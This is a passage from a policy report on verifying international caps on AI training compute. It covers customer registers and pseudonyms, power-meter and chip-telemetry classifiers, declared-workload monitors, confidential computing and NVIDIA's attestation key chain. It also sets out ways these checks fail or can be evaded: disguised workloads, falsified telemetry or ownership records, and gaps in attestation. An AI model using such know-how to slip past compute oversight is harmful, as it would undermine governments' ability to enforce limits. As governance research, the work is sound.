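The rule may not survive in this form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to gain authority over such rentals. Congress has not passed the bill. Data centers that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a license, and the public can comment on the rule until January 19.

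Data centers and their suppliers will hold most of the new records, and the US government will see them when someone applies for a license or comes under investigation. Other governments want records too. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reported.

### European powers over developers

The European Union's AI Act is aimed at companies that develop general-purpose models and places few obligations on the data center operators that rent them computing power. Article 91 lets the European Commission demand a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to judge compliance. If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model, with access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The Commission has been able to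 use these powers since August 2026, and it can fine a developer that refuses.

These powers give the Commission more information than any customer register would, since source code reveals far more than a bill, but they apply to fewer people. The Commission would not use them on the hospital or the university at the invented site unless they released a general-purpose model of their own. Article 78 also requires officials to keep information confidential, protect trade secrets and source code, request only data that is strictly necessary, and delete it once they no longer need it.

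That duty restrains officials who have already seen the secret, and it works because European courts can enforce it. Customers would have no court that could enforce it against an inspector from a rival state, so an international agreement could copy the wording of Article 78 without giving them the same protection.

### Whether an inspector needs names

The five facts needed for a compute cap do not include customers' names, but names help to link jobs into runs. Suppose five different companies rent the chips for the forbidden run described earlier, which consisted of five jobs, each using a quarter of the cap. If one parent company owns all five, there are several ways to link the rentals through ownership records.

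The most direct approach is a named register. Every operator reports each large customer by name, with its owner, chips and hours, and the inspector adds up the totals for each owner. The inspector finds the five companies immediately if their ownership is on record. The inspector also learns that a ministry is a tenant, that a start-up has tripled its computing since the spring, and that a university has begun a project bigger than any it has announced. Because a small firm has few projects, the inspector can learn more about its plans from its entry than about any one product of a large cloud company from that company's total.

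A pseudonymous register replaces the customer's name with a code that stays the same wherever the customer rents. A registrar checks ownership and gives all five companies the code of their common parent, so the inspector can add up the rentals without learning whose they are. If the registrar gave each company its own code, the inspector would see five separate totals, each of them legal. Pseudonyms can therefore hide customers' identities without weakening detection, as long as someone checks ownership before issuing them.

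If operators derived the codes from company registration numbers with a public formula, anyone could run the formula on every registered company and work out which company each code stands for. The registrar therefore needs a secret key or a private list of random codes, and anyone who obtains either can decode the whole register.

A constant code also links all of a customer's runs over time. If the university publishes a paper stating that it used 900 chips at a certain site for two months, a reader of the register can probably find the matching entry, and with it everything else the university has run under that code. Changing the codes every month would limit how much a match reveals, but the inspector could then no longer add up the computation in a four-month run. Each code therefore has to last at least as long as the longest run the inspector wants to catch. A pseudonym gives the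 developer with 14,000 chips almost no protection, because few companies rent on that scale.

Under another arrangement, the inspector would not see any register. Operators or an independent body would do the matching and report only when the combined total for one owner passes a threshold. An operator working alone can match only its own customers, so if the five companies rent from five operators, no operator would see the combined total. A third party that receives records from every operator can add up the totals and send the inspector a single notice about the common owner only.

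| Who matches | Who can read the names | Five companies with one recorded owner | What a researcher or small firm reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector, from a named register | Registrar and inspector | Found | Name, owner, chips and hours, to the inspector |
| Inspector, from constant pseudonyms | Registrar | Found, if the code follows the owner | A history that one published detail may identify |
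| Each operator | That operator | Found only if all rent from the same operator | Ownership papers, to its own landlord |
| Third party | Third party | Found | Name and history, to the third party only, unless there is an alert |

Third-party matching protects bystanders best, but an inspector who receives no alert cannot tell from that alone whether nobody has exceeded the threshold or the matcher has missed something. The inspector could test the matcher with invented customers whose totals ought to trigger an alert. Because the third party would hold the complete list of names, it would be a target for spies, and the governments would have to agree on who should run it.

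All of these methods fail if the ownership records are false. BIS has tried to make its checks harder to evade by tracing ownership up to the ultimate parent. In May 2026 it confirmed that the license requirement for advanced chips covers foreign subsidiaries of companies from restricted countries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But showing the inspector names instead of codes does little to solve the problem, because both registers would contain the same false records. Matching jobs by fingerprints of their weights does not depend on ownership.

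The registration threshold probably matters more to small customers than whether the register uses names or codes. The American threshold of 750 chips would be too high for a cap of 10²⁵, because two customers with just under 750 chips each could together reach the cap in 77 days. A register that started at 200 chips would exclude the hospital but still include the university. Egan and Heim's idea of a movable threshold is useful here, although the pressure would mostly be to lower it.

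Inspectors don't need customers' names for routine checks. Codes that follow the owner or alerts from a third party detect as much as names would, and the inspector can ask for a name once a total looks wrong. The home government is the obvious party to ask, since it can compel the operator to answer and is accountable for the violation in any case. This works when a company has broken the rules against its government's wishes. If the government itself is behind the run, it may also control the registrar and the company records, so an inspector who demanded names would get only those it chose to supply. In that case the ministry could withhold its name with little harm to the agreement, because the inspector would have to judge its 3,000 chips by physical and technical evidence anyway.

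## What power meters and chip telemetry reveal

If the ministry at the hypothetical data center keeps its name off the register, the inspector still has to find out whether its 3,000 chips are translating documents or training a model. Measuring the chips' power use provides some evidence without opening any files, because training uses energy in a different pattern from inference. Several studies in 2026 measured how much an outsider can learn from that pattern.

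### How training shows up in the power supply

A training run repeats one short step many thousands of times. Each step starts with the forward and backward passes described earlier and ends with an optimizer update, which changes the weights. The two passes keep the chip's arithmetic circuits busy. During the update the chip probably spends most of its time waiting for memory, so its power draw dips briefly. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update, which inference lacks, makes training stand out more than anything else does.

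A large training run also has a slower rhythm, with a cycle of about one second, because each chip processes its own share of the examples and then all the chips exchange results before the next step. According to *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025), computation takes up 55 to 80 percent of each cycle, and power drops during the exchange. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95 percent of their load within a fraction of a second. An inference service has no such shared cycle, since users' requests arrive at random. It also runs further below its equipment's power limits. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training peaks left about 3 percent of rated power unused and inference peaks about 21 percent.

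The power swings are large enough to worry engineers for reasons unrelated to arms control. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes one operator's work to smooth them. Such smoothing can reduce what inspectors learn from an outside meter.

Power companies may also notice this rhythm. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) looks for it in the monitoring data that grid operators already collect. When a single training job runs on several campuses, their power draw rises and falls together. This pattern could help an inspector link jobs into runs, which is otherwise difficult. A developer may also be revealing a large run to its electricity supplier before any inspector arrives.

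### From a recording to a label

Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a sensor around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and took 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time. Their 930 ordinary recordings covered 25 non-AI workloads, such as sorting numbers or sitting idle, and 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training.

Software then reduced each recording to 30 numbers. Fourteen of them give the share of the signal in different frequency bands, from slow swings to very fast flickers. Others describe how regularly the pattern repeats, or how much of the time the chip is quiet. None of the 30 depends on how much current the chip draws overall. A classifier made of many decision trees that vote used these numbers to decide whether the chip was doing AI work and, if so, whether it was training. The researchers fitted the trees to labeled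 recordings of some models and tested them on recordings of other models. The classifier was right for 97 percent of the recordings.

A much slower sensor would do nearly as well. At 38,000 readings a second, the classifier still got about 95 percent right, because almost all of the useful signal lies at low frequencies. But the test covered only one chip, and in its inference runs the models only read text, whereas a chatbot also generates it. Generating text loads the chip differently because it depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic.

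### Who takes the measurement

Chips also have built-in counters that report figures such as power, temperature and memory in use. Operators already collect this telemetry to keep their machines running properly. For *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier distinguished training from all other workloads with 98.2 percent accuracy. It also worked on types of chip that they had not used to fit it, which matters because few data centers have only one type.

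Telemetry is slower and coarser than a sensor on the cable. *PowerSensor3* (2025) notes that built-in power sensors typically return averages and update at low rates. A more serious problem is that the operator's own software reads the counters. This is acceptable when a cloud company is checking its tenants, because the company trusts its own software. But an inspector who suspects the company, or the government behind it, would be relying on figures that the suspect could have falsified. Rahman and Tajdari acknowledge that their result holds only if nobody can alter the readings inside the chip, the chip signs them, and the inspector can confirm which monitoring program is running.

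An inspector who owns the meter does not need those guarantees from the chip, because the meter sits outside the processor and its readings don't pass through the operator's software. But the inspector needs physical access to the racks, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that someone would have to be on site continuously. The meter also needs protection against tampering.

The telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari call "content-agnostic" includes no weights, training data or code, but an inspector can still infer facts about a customer's computation from it. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, so the memory in use on the hospital's 60 chips puts an upper limit on the size of its tumor model. The readings also show when the hospital is busy. A fast sensor on the cable measures only current, but in far more detail. Other researchers have recovered the designs of models from broadly similar physical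 signals.

### False suspicion

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier was 98 percent accurate, but it mistook about 3 percent of other work for training, which would cause many false alarms at a large site. If that rate held for the ministry's 3,000 translation chips, about 90 of them would look like training chips at any moment. Chance errors would fade if the inspector kept watching the same chips, but errors caused by the nature of the work would persist.

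Disguising workloads lowers the detection rate, in the worst cases to below 50 percent. Researchers respond by refitting their classifiers to disguised examples, but this can make the classifiers mislabel honest customers' workloads more often. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used new recordings from an H200 to test two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published. When a model was reading prompts, the original classifier mislabeled 2.4 percent of the recordings as training, while the refitted one mislabeled all of them.

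This would be particularly bad for the ministry, because its document-sorting program mostly reads long texts and writes short labels, the type of work that the refitted classifier got wrong. The ministry's chips would be under permanent suspicion, and it could clear itself only by explaining what it was doing.

### Checking work against a declaration

Kimpson tested a different approach, which Scher and Thiergart had proposed. Each customer declares its work, the inspector records the current while that work runs, and a monitor raises an alarm whenever the current stops matching the recordings. The inspector can fit the monitor without examples of forbidden training, but needs them to test it.

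The experiment used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, which ran a small language model with 168 million weights. On the test day, the monitor caught all 188 episodes of undeclared training, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours and generated text for less than half an hour. That is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour on busy chips.

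The method looks more useful for the 2,040 chips that the operator reports as idle, since an unused chip holds no customer secrets. But one false alarm in eight hours on one chip would mean about 240 an hour across all 2,040. The estimate is crude because it rests on a single alarm, but inspectors would need some way to filter out brief alarms.

The main drawback for customers is that any undeclared work can set off the alarm, not only AI training. When the test chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8 percent of the time. A classifier would normally label the university's protein simulations as irrelevant. Under this method, the university has to declare each program and let the inspector record it, and it may have to do so again if it rewrites its code.

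The recordings also have to be complete and genuine. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of them, the monitor flagged all prompt reading. Recordings from a single day quickly went out of date, and the monitor flagged 29 percent of the same work on other days. Kimpson therefore wants inspectors to spread the recording over several sessions and witness it themselves. He compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but does not prove a violation. Inspectors would presumably begin by asking the customer what it had been running.

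### One meter for the whole site

A meter on the main supply is less intrusive because it measures only the tenants' combined power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether such a meter could still detect the once-a-second power swings of a large training run. The paper used simulated power traces and had no measurements from a real site. In each trace, one large training or inference job took about 90 percent of the computing power, while eight small training and fine-tuning jobs ran in the background.

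The beat of a real run drifts, for instance when a chip overheats and all the others have to wait for it. A test for one fixed frequency then loses the signal. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a tone as it moves. With five minutes of data, it detected at least 96 percent of the training runs and raised false alarms in 1 percent of the periods without a large run. The meter needs only two readings a second, as long as each is an average over no more than half a second.

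A false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute period produces about three false alarms a day. The researchers reduced this to three in 2,000 simulated days by combining the evidence from each whole day. False alarms caused by regular patterns unrelated to training are harder to remove. Kimpson and colleagues mention a chip's own power management and large batches of inference, both of which can repeat at a pace similar to training.

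The invented site also differs from the simulated ones because its AI developer openly trains a model there. A meter on the main supply would detect training all day, and the inspector would learn nothing new. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector would also find permitted training and cannot measure a run's size. A site meter is therefore better suited to a full pause, under which any training rhythm is suspicious, than to a cap. To enforce a cap, the inspector would want separate meters on each tenant's racks, which would reveal each tenant's working pattern.

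| | Chip telemetry | Inspector's sensor on a chip | Inspector's meter on the main supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the reading | Operator, unless the chip protects it | Inspector | Inspector |
| What it measures | Power, memory in use, temperature and other counters | Current | Total power |
| Readings a second | 1 | 38,000 to 10 million in the tests | 2 or more |
| What it shows about customers | Activity and memory use, chip by chip | Activity in fine detail, chip by chip | The combined activity of all tenants |
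| Evidence so far | Nine types of GPU | One type of GPU | Simulated sites |

### How much computation a power trace can exclude

A compute cap sets a quantity, and the classifiers above only identify a type. One might expect quantity to be the easier question for a power meter, since every operation costs energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from this equation:

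P = r × F + P₀

A chip's power draw in watts is P = P₀ + rF, where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the overhead, the power the chip draws for everything except calculation. The meter measures P, and the inspector wants to know F. If r and P₀ were fixed, the inspector could calculate F as (P − P₀)/r.

On the A100, an older Nvidia data center chip, the researchers measured values of r from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). The number format accounts for most of this range. The numbers that the chip multiplies also change r by a factor of nearly two, because they determine how many transistors switch. The same power draw can therefore come from a few operations that each use a lot of energy or from many that each use little.

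Kimpson and colleagues express the resulting doubt as a single number, β (beta), calculated for the worst case. It is an upper limit on how much undeclared computation could be consistent with a power trace, as a fraction of what the machine could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format. A β of 0.1 would mean the undeclared work could amount to at most a tenth of the machine's capacity.

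An A100 can do 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Suppose a customer declares work that uses 42 percent of this capacity. At the measured 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation, the declared work alone could draw anywhere from 144 to 287 watts. Uncertainty about the overhead widens this range by another 41 watts, so the inspector has to tolerate a range of 184 watts. At half a picojoule per operation, the lowest figure the researchers found for additional work, 184 watts would be enough for about 3.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. This is 1.16 times the chip's declared capacity, so β is 1.16.

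The figure can exceed 1 because the chip calculates twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The declared work leaves 58 percent of the chip's time free, which at double speed also gives 1.16. In this worst case, the inspector can rule out nothing more with the power trace than with the number of chips and the declared hours alone. The 1.16 figure also assumes that someone has confirmed that the declared work took place in the declared format. The true limit may be lower, since there may be no real job that combines all the worst values, but the researchers showed in practice that it is at least 0.41.

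### What it takes to narrow the gap

The table below shows how β falls as the inspector learns or assumes more. Each row keeps the knowledge and assumptions of the rows above it. The last column uses β to calculate the shortest time in which undeclared work on the ministry's 3,000 chips, at 10¹⁵ operations a second each, could reach 10²⁵ operations. That column is only an illustration, because the researchers measured single A100s and have no version of β for a whole site.

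| What the inspector adds | Type of addition | β | Time to 10²⁵ undeclared operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power trace, plus a check of the declared work and its number format | Measurement and disclosure | 1.16 | 33 days |
| A rerun of the declared work on the inspector's own hardware | Disclosure | 0.34 | 113 days |
| Undeclared work costs at least as much energy per operation as a language model that the researchers measured | Assumption | 0.071 | 543 days |
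| The chip was in use throughout, which narrows the range of overhead | Assumption | 0.059 | 654 days |

The rerun discloses the most. By running the declared work again, the inspector measures how much energy it uses and no longer has to allow for the whole range from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. But the energy depends on the values in the calculation, so the rerun has to use the customer's real data. The ministry's documents therefore have to be on a machine that the inspector trusts.

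Even this works only if the inspector knows the clock speed of the customer's chips, because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which makes each operation use more energy. Kimpson and colleagues say that no verifier can establish the clock speed today. Without it, β stays at about 1, and handing over the customer's data achieves very little.

The last two rows require information about undeclared work, which no customer can supply, so they rely on assumptions. Assuming that this work resembles a language model is reasonable if the concern is secret AI training, and it reduces β almost fivefold. An inspector might be able to support that assumption with a classifier that recognizes the type of work, but the study did not test that combination.

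Meters are therefore much better at showing what type of work a chip is doing than how much. The ministry could accept this fairly easily because it wants to prove that its chips did no training. A sensor on its racks could provide good evidence of that, provided that the classifier handles document sorting correctly, but the sensor would also record when the chips were busy.

The AI developer's position is worse, because everyone knows it is training. In the earlier example of a legal run, 5,000 chips did 9 × 10²⁴ operations in a little over seven weeks, 10²⁴ below the cap. At full speed they could have done about 2.2 × 10²⁵ in that time. Even a β of 0.059, if it applied to these chips, would leave up to 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations unexplained, enough to put the total over the cap. To show that it stayed within the limit, the developer would have to declare the run in detail and let someone repeat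 parts of it, using the code and data that power metering was meant to keep out of the inspection.

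## What confidential computing hides and what attestation shows

To prove the size of its training run, an AI developer may have to give somebody access to its code and data. With confidential computing, it could give that access to a machine instead of a person. The hardware keeps a workload encrypted while it runs, so even the operator cannot read it. Cloud companies already sell this service to customers with medical or financial data. The hardware also produces attestations, which are signed statements about the chips and software in use. Customers use them to check the cloud company's systems, and an inspector could ask for them too.

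### A confidential workload from start to finish

Suppose the hospital runs its tumor-detection program on a rented server with eight of NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Confidential mode stops the operator's administrators from reading the scans in memory, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. The main steps are:

1. The server's main processor sets up an enclave, here a separate virtual computer, and encrypts its memory with a key that no software can read.
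2. The software in the enclave and each AI chip agree on a temporary secret key and encrypt whatever passes between them. Blackwell chips also encrypt the data they send each other.
3. As the enclave starts, the hardware takes a fingerprint of each piece of software and adds it to a record.
4. The hospital sends a random number and receives signed reports that include it, which shows that they are new. The processor's report contains the software record, and each AI chip's report identifies the chip and its firmware.
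5. The hospital's key service compares the reports with the values it expects. If they match, it sends the keys that unlock the program, the model and the scans.

The software record grows by a simple rule:

new record = fingerprint of (old record + fingerprint of the next component)

Its final value therefore depends on every component and on the order in which they loaded. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) reports that the checks for one processor and one H200 took about 1.2 seconds. The test software had to skip some checks, partly because it did not recognize all of the H200's measurements.

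| Step | Operator sees | Hospital sees | Inspector sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted memory | Which server the hospital has, and scrambled memory | Its own program and data | Nothing |
| Protected link | How much data passes, and when | The same data in readable form | Nothing |
| Measurement | The start-up software, which the operator loads | The fingerprints it expects | Nothing |
| Signed reports | Fingerprints and firmware versions | Whether the chips are genuine and the software unaltered | Chip type, firmware versions and fingerprints, if someone shares the reports |
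| Release of keys | That the job has started | The program at work and its results | Nothing more |

Confidential mode also limits what the operator can see of the chips. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, it turns off the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing, and reduces remote management to basic information about the card's health. This is good for the hospital, but it probably removes much of the telemetry that Rahman and Tajdari's training classifier relied on. A sensor on the power cable should still work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that confidential mode left energy use unchanged or slightly lower.

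The protection has gaps that better encryption would not close. Many data centers manage their machines with a program called Kubernetes. Schambach and colleagues point out that Kubernetes administrators can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine. Their system therefore gives the keys only to the measured application and blocks copying of its memory. The hospital's own software can also expose secrets, for example by sending scans for a second opinion to an outside service that can read them.

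### What a fingerprint tells an inspector

A shared attestation report gives the inspector good evidence that the hospital's server contains genuine chips of a certain type, which is the first of the five facts needed to enforce a compute cap. The report is much less useful for establishing the fourth, whether the work was training.

The software fingerprint is a string of perhaps 96 letters and digits. Nobody can work backward from it to the program, and changing even one comma in the program produces a string that looks unrelated. If the hospital's fingerprint changes between Monday and Tuesday, the hospital may have corrected a spelling mistake or replaced its tumor detector with a program that trains language models. The hospital can tell which because it has both programs, but an inspector who has neither learns only that an unknown program started.

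Attestation typically happens once, at startup, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026), so a single report does not show how long the program ran. An inspector who wants to count chip-hours needs fresh reports at intervals or some other record of time. The fingerprint must also cover every setting that affects the program's behavior. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers omissions from the fingerprint perhaps the most likely way for such a system to fail.

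### Giving the fingerprint a meaning

The simplest solution is a list of approved programs. Inspectors examine a program once, record its fingerprint and accept any later report that matches. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft already publishes a similar list for a confidential AI service on its Azure cloud, covering the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions. A list would suit the hospital, which may use the same detector for months, and the ministry if its translation software rarely changes. The inspector would also learn exactly which program each of them uses, unless a third party compares the fingerprints.

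A list of approved programs would be nearly unworkable for the AI developer. If its researchers start 200 experiments a day, each with slightly different code, the inspector receives 200 unknown fingerprints daily, and the developer would have to submit every version and wait for an answer. The university would have a milder form of this problem whenever a student changed the protein simulation. Approving a general programming environment would not solve it, because such an environment can run almost anything, including training.

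A monitoring program avoids most of this delay. It runs beside the customer's workload, and the inspector needs to recognize only the monitor's fingerprint, so the customer can rewrite its own code every hour. The monitor might report that the ministry's chips did no training, or that the developer's run has used 9 × 10²⁴ operations. It could also record fingerprints of the weights to link jobs into runs.

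The most ambitious version puts the monitor in separate hardware. *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposes an open-source, tamper-resistant device that could limit the total operations in a training run, under rules that several governments set together. Ansari notes that all of the chip's traffic would pass through the device, and that published work has not settled how much this would slow the chip.

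Software monitors are closer to use, though mostly for other rules. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built one that compares an AI agent's actions with a policy and records each verdict for a regulator. The monitor slowed the work by less than 1 percent. They argue that running a model in an enclave is not enough for compliance without such a mechanism. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) applies a similar idea to training under a privacy rule. Training produces a certificate, and the regulator does not have to observe every operation as long as trusted hardware or later audits cover the parts that matter to the rule.

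Counting operations is harder than logging an agent's actions. To protect customers, full confidential mode disables the chip's performance counters, which would be an obvious source for the count. The monitor would need either protected access to the counters or another way to estimate the total, such as from the jobs that the software sends to the chip. Customers could reasonably worry that either source would reveal more than the total.

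How often the monitor reports also affects how much it reveals. A daily operation count would show when the developer started a large run and when it stopped to fix a problem. A single report of "below the cap" or "above the cap" at the end of the run would reveal far less, but the inspector wouldn't learn of a violation until then unless the monitor also sent an alert when the total passed the cap.

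A third method is to have a program review the customer's code inside an enclave. The customer sends its encrypted code to a reviewing program whose fingerprint both sides recognize. That program reads the code, builds the version that will run and signs a statement such as "The program with this fingerprint does inference only." The code never leaves the enclave. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) describes a related goal, in which a company could prove a claim about a model's general design without revealing the weights, and perhaps without revealing all of the code.

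Developers already run automatic tests whenever they change their code, so one more check might add only minutes. Wrongly rejecting harmless code is a more serious problem, because the developer then has to stop work and either rewrite the code or show it to a human. Code review also cannot enforce a cap by itself, because the same training program can run for an hour or for three months. It would work best for the ministry, whose claim is about the type of work and not the amount.

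### Who reviews the monitor

A monitor inside the enclave has access to what the enclave is supposed to hide. The developer needs to know that the monitor sends out only the agreed answer, and the inspector needs to know that the answer is correct. Neither can establish this by trusting the company that wrote the monitor. *Confidential Computing & TEEs*, documentation from Lucid, a company that sells such software, lists bugs in enclave code among the things that enclaves do not protect against.

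The best arrangement is to publish the monitor's source code, so that both governments, the operator and any customer can examine it. The hospital takes no part in the negotiations, but it could hire an expert to look. The inspector sees only the fingerprint of the finished program, so somebody also has to confirm that the program was built from the published source code. Gloria Z recommends reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source code with the same tools gets an identical program. She notes that fully reproducible builds are not yet the norm, and that developers often rely on a trusted building service such as GitHub Actions instead. Microsoft owns GitHub Actions, so it would be a poor choice for an agreement between the United States and China.

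Security updates would also be a problem. As soon as someone finds a flaw in the monitor, the existing version becomes unsafe. If several governments must approve every new version, customers may have to choose for weeks between stopping work and using a monitor that could leak their secrets. An agreement would need a fast procedure for repairs, separate from the one for changing what the monitor reports, so that an urgent repair doesn't become a way to collect more information.

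### Confidential computing in 2026

For several years, confidential mode was of little use for large models because it covered only one AI chip at a time. NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, later gained a mode for eight chips, but it leaves the fast links between them unencrypted, according to Nertney and Mandakolathur. The next generation, Blackwell, encrypts those links. VentureBeat reports that the newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 main processors.

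The developer's 14,000 chips would fill 1,750 servers of eight chips each, or about 195 such racks. An inspector would want proof that all the chips belonged to the declared work, rather than 195 unrelated reports. A talk on NVIDIA's attestation system at the Confidential Computing Summit (2026) described the challenge of checking even one rack's dozens of chips and switches as a single system.

Confidential computing has become considerably faster, although most of the favorable figures come from companies that sell it. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the vendor Confidential.ai, tested the same eight Blackwell B200 chips with confidential mode on and off.

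| Who measured | Chips | Work | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Up to eight B200s | Inference, well configured | About 1–3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200s | Inference, standard software | 30–40% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |
| NVIDIA | B300s | Inference | 1.0–7.5% |
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Inference with a small model | 35–63% |

The range is wide because encryption slows communication but not the chips' calculations. Work that sends many small instructions to the chip slows most, though software can avoid much of the delay by bundling them. Training is harder to speed up because the chips constantly exchange results. At a slowdown of 10 to 13 percent, the developer's seven-week run would take roughly a week longer. The slowdown could be greater, since Asad and Grunseid did not measure work spread over several servers.

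Ansari's feasibility taxonomy (April 2026) rates enclaves for checking AI workloads as "requires R&D". One reason it gives, that confidential mode on AI chips does not support using several chips at once, was already out of date. The rating still seems right for a treaty, because the inspected party may be a state with physical access to the machines. But for inference under ordinary regulation, *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that companies could comply with a requirement to use enclaves within two to three years by adapting existing systems.

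Some products already package attestations for outsiders. Lucid's "AI Passport" contains fingerprints of the model, the safety checks, the software that runs them and its settings. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech*, the company's software can also give a yes or no answer on whether a chip is training. A rival product, Verifiable Compute, gives auditors a summary without details of the model or data and takes about 10 percent of the computing, according to the speaker in *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*.

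Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a more demanding test, which the company is now building on two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. Customers' jobs come with a signed description, which a device in the cluster compares with attestations, power readings and network measurements. The device then issues a receipt without keeping the traffic. The institute will plan attacks on the system without showing Lucid the plan, and will publish the results even if they are bad.

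One target is to estimate computation from power to within 10 percent on standard H100 tests. For a run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, an error of that size could put the estimate at 9.9 × 10²⁴, just below the cap of 10²⁵. Lucid says that the system is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to a hundred thousand chips.

### Whether privacy and verification conflict

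Gloria Z, writing as a fellow in the technical governance program of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the choice between privacy and verification "perhaps a false dichotomy". The institute does not necessarily share her views. Some people concerned about AI safety conclude that private AI services must be eliminated, because no one can police activity that is hidden from everyone.

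She argues that inspectors can check how a system handles data without reading the data. Apple, WhatsApp and Google have published designs for private AI services in which the user's app checks an attestation before it sends anything. An auditor could make the same check to confirm that every request passes through a safety filter and that the software logs the computation it uses. Neither the auditor nor the company would have to read any conversations. The method could also show whether a government was misusing AI for surveillance. Because customers already pay for privacy, companies have a commercial reason to build much of what inspectors need.

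This argument is convincing for the content of stable workloads. The hospital could keep its scans secret from the operator and still prove that it runs an approved detector, which would give it more privacy than an ordinary server with no inspection. The developer could protect its code too, if a trustworthy monitor existed. The conflict remains for metadata, because an operation count is useful to an inspector for the same reason it is useful to a competitor.

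Gloria Z also acknowledges that an attestation covers only the enclave that produced it, not chips elsewhere in the building. She calculates that in a data center with 10,000 chips, an unexplained 1 percent could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days. She sees no settled design for verifying a whole site, and suggests combining attestations with power readings, spot checks and reruns of declared work.

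Because the same hardware serves both purposes, someone who broke the enclave might be able to read the hospital's scans and also falsify the inspector's reports. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* therefore describes a system in which the two sides do not have to trust any digital component in common. It relies on physical monitoring, simple analog parts that both sides can inspect, and repeating the same computation on separate machines.

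## Who holds the attestation keys

The hospital sends its scans to a rented server only after the chips' signed reports pass a check, so the scans' privacy depends on whoever can make a signature pass, which for NVIDIA's chips is NVIDIA. The company has published only an outline of the system. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) works out many of the details from recordings of what passes between an H100 and the software that controls it.

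### From a fuse to a root certificate

When NVIDIA makes a chip, it burns a unique secret number, the device identity key, into fuses in the chip. Nobody can change this key afterwards. Each time the chip starts, it combines the key with fingerprints of its firmware to produce a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. If the firmware has been altered, the attestation key will be different.

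Both keys have a private half, which stays inside the chip and makes signatures, and a public half, which anyone can use to check those signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular holder. The hospital's checking software follows a chain of five certificates.

| Certificate | Who signs it | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The chip, with its identity key | The chip |
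| Device identity | NVIDIA's provisioning authority | The chip |
| Provisioner | NVIDIA, with the key for that chip model | NVIDIA's driver |
| Model | NVIDIA, with its root key | NVIDIA's driver |
| Root | NVIDIA, with the same root key | The software's own copy |

The software uses its own copy of the root certificate because a tampered driver could supply a false one. No higher authority certifies the root, so anyone who accepts the chain is trusting NVIDIA.

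NVIDIA runs the two online services that complete the check. The software uses one to find out whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the certificates, and the other to get lists of fingerprints for valid firmware. A chip's report has room for 64 fingerprints, which the software compares with the ones NVIDIA lists for that firmware version. If any fingerprint doesn't match, the chip fails the check.

The server's main processor has a separate chain, which ends at the processor's maker, usually Intel or AMD. The hospital therefore trusts two companies, and a false certificate from either could expose its scans.

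### What a key holder could do

Attestation keys are signing keys and cannot decrypt data. The enclave and an H100 encrypt the traffic between them with 44 temporary keys, generated anew at every startup, so someone who stole NVIDIA's root key could not use it to decrypt a recording of the hospital's traffic from last month.

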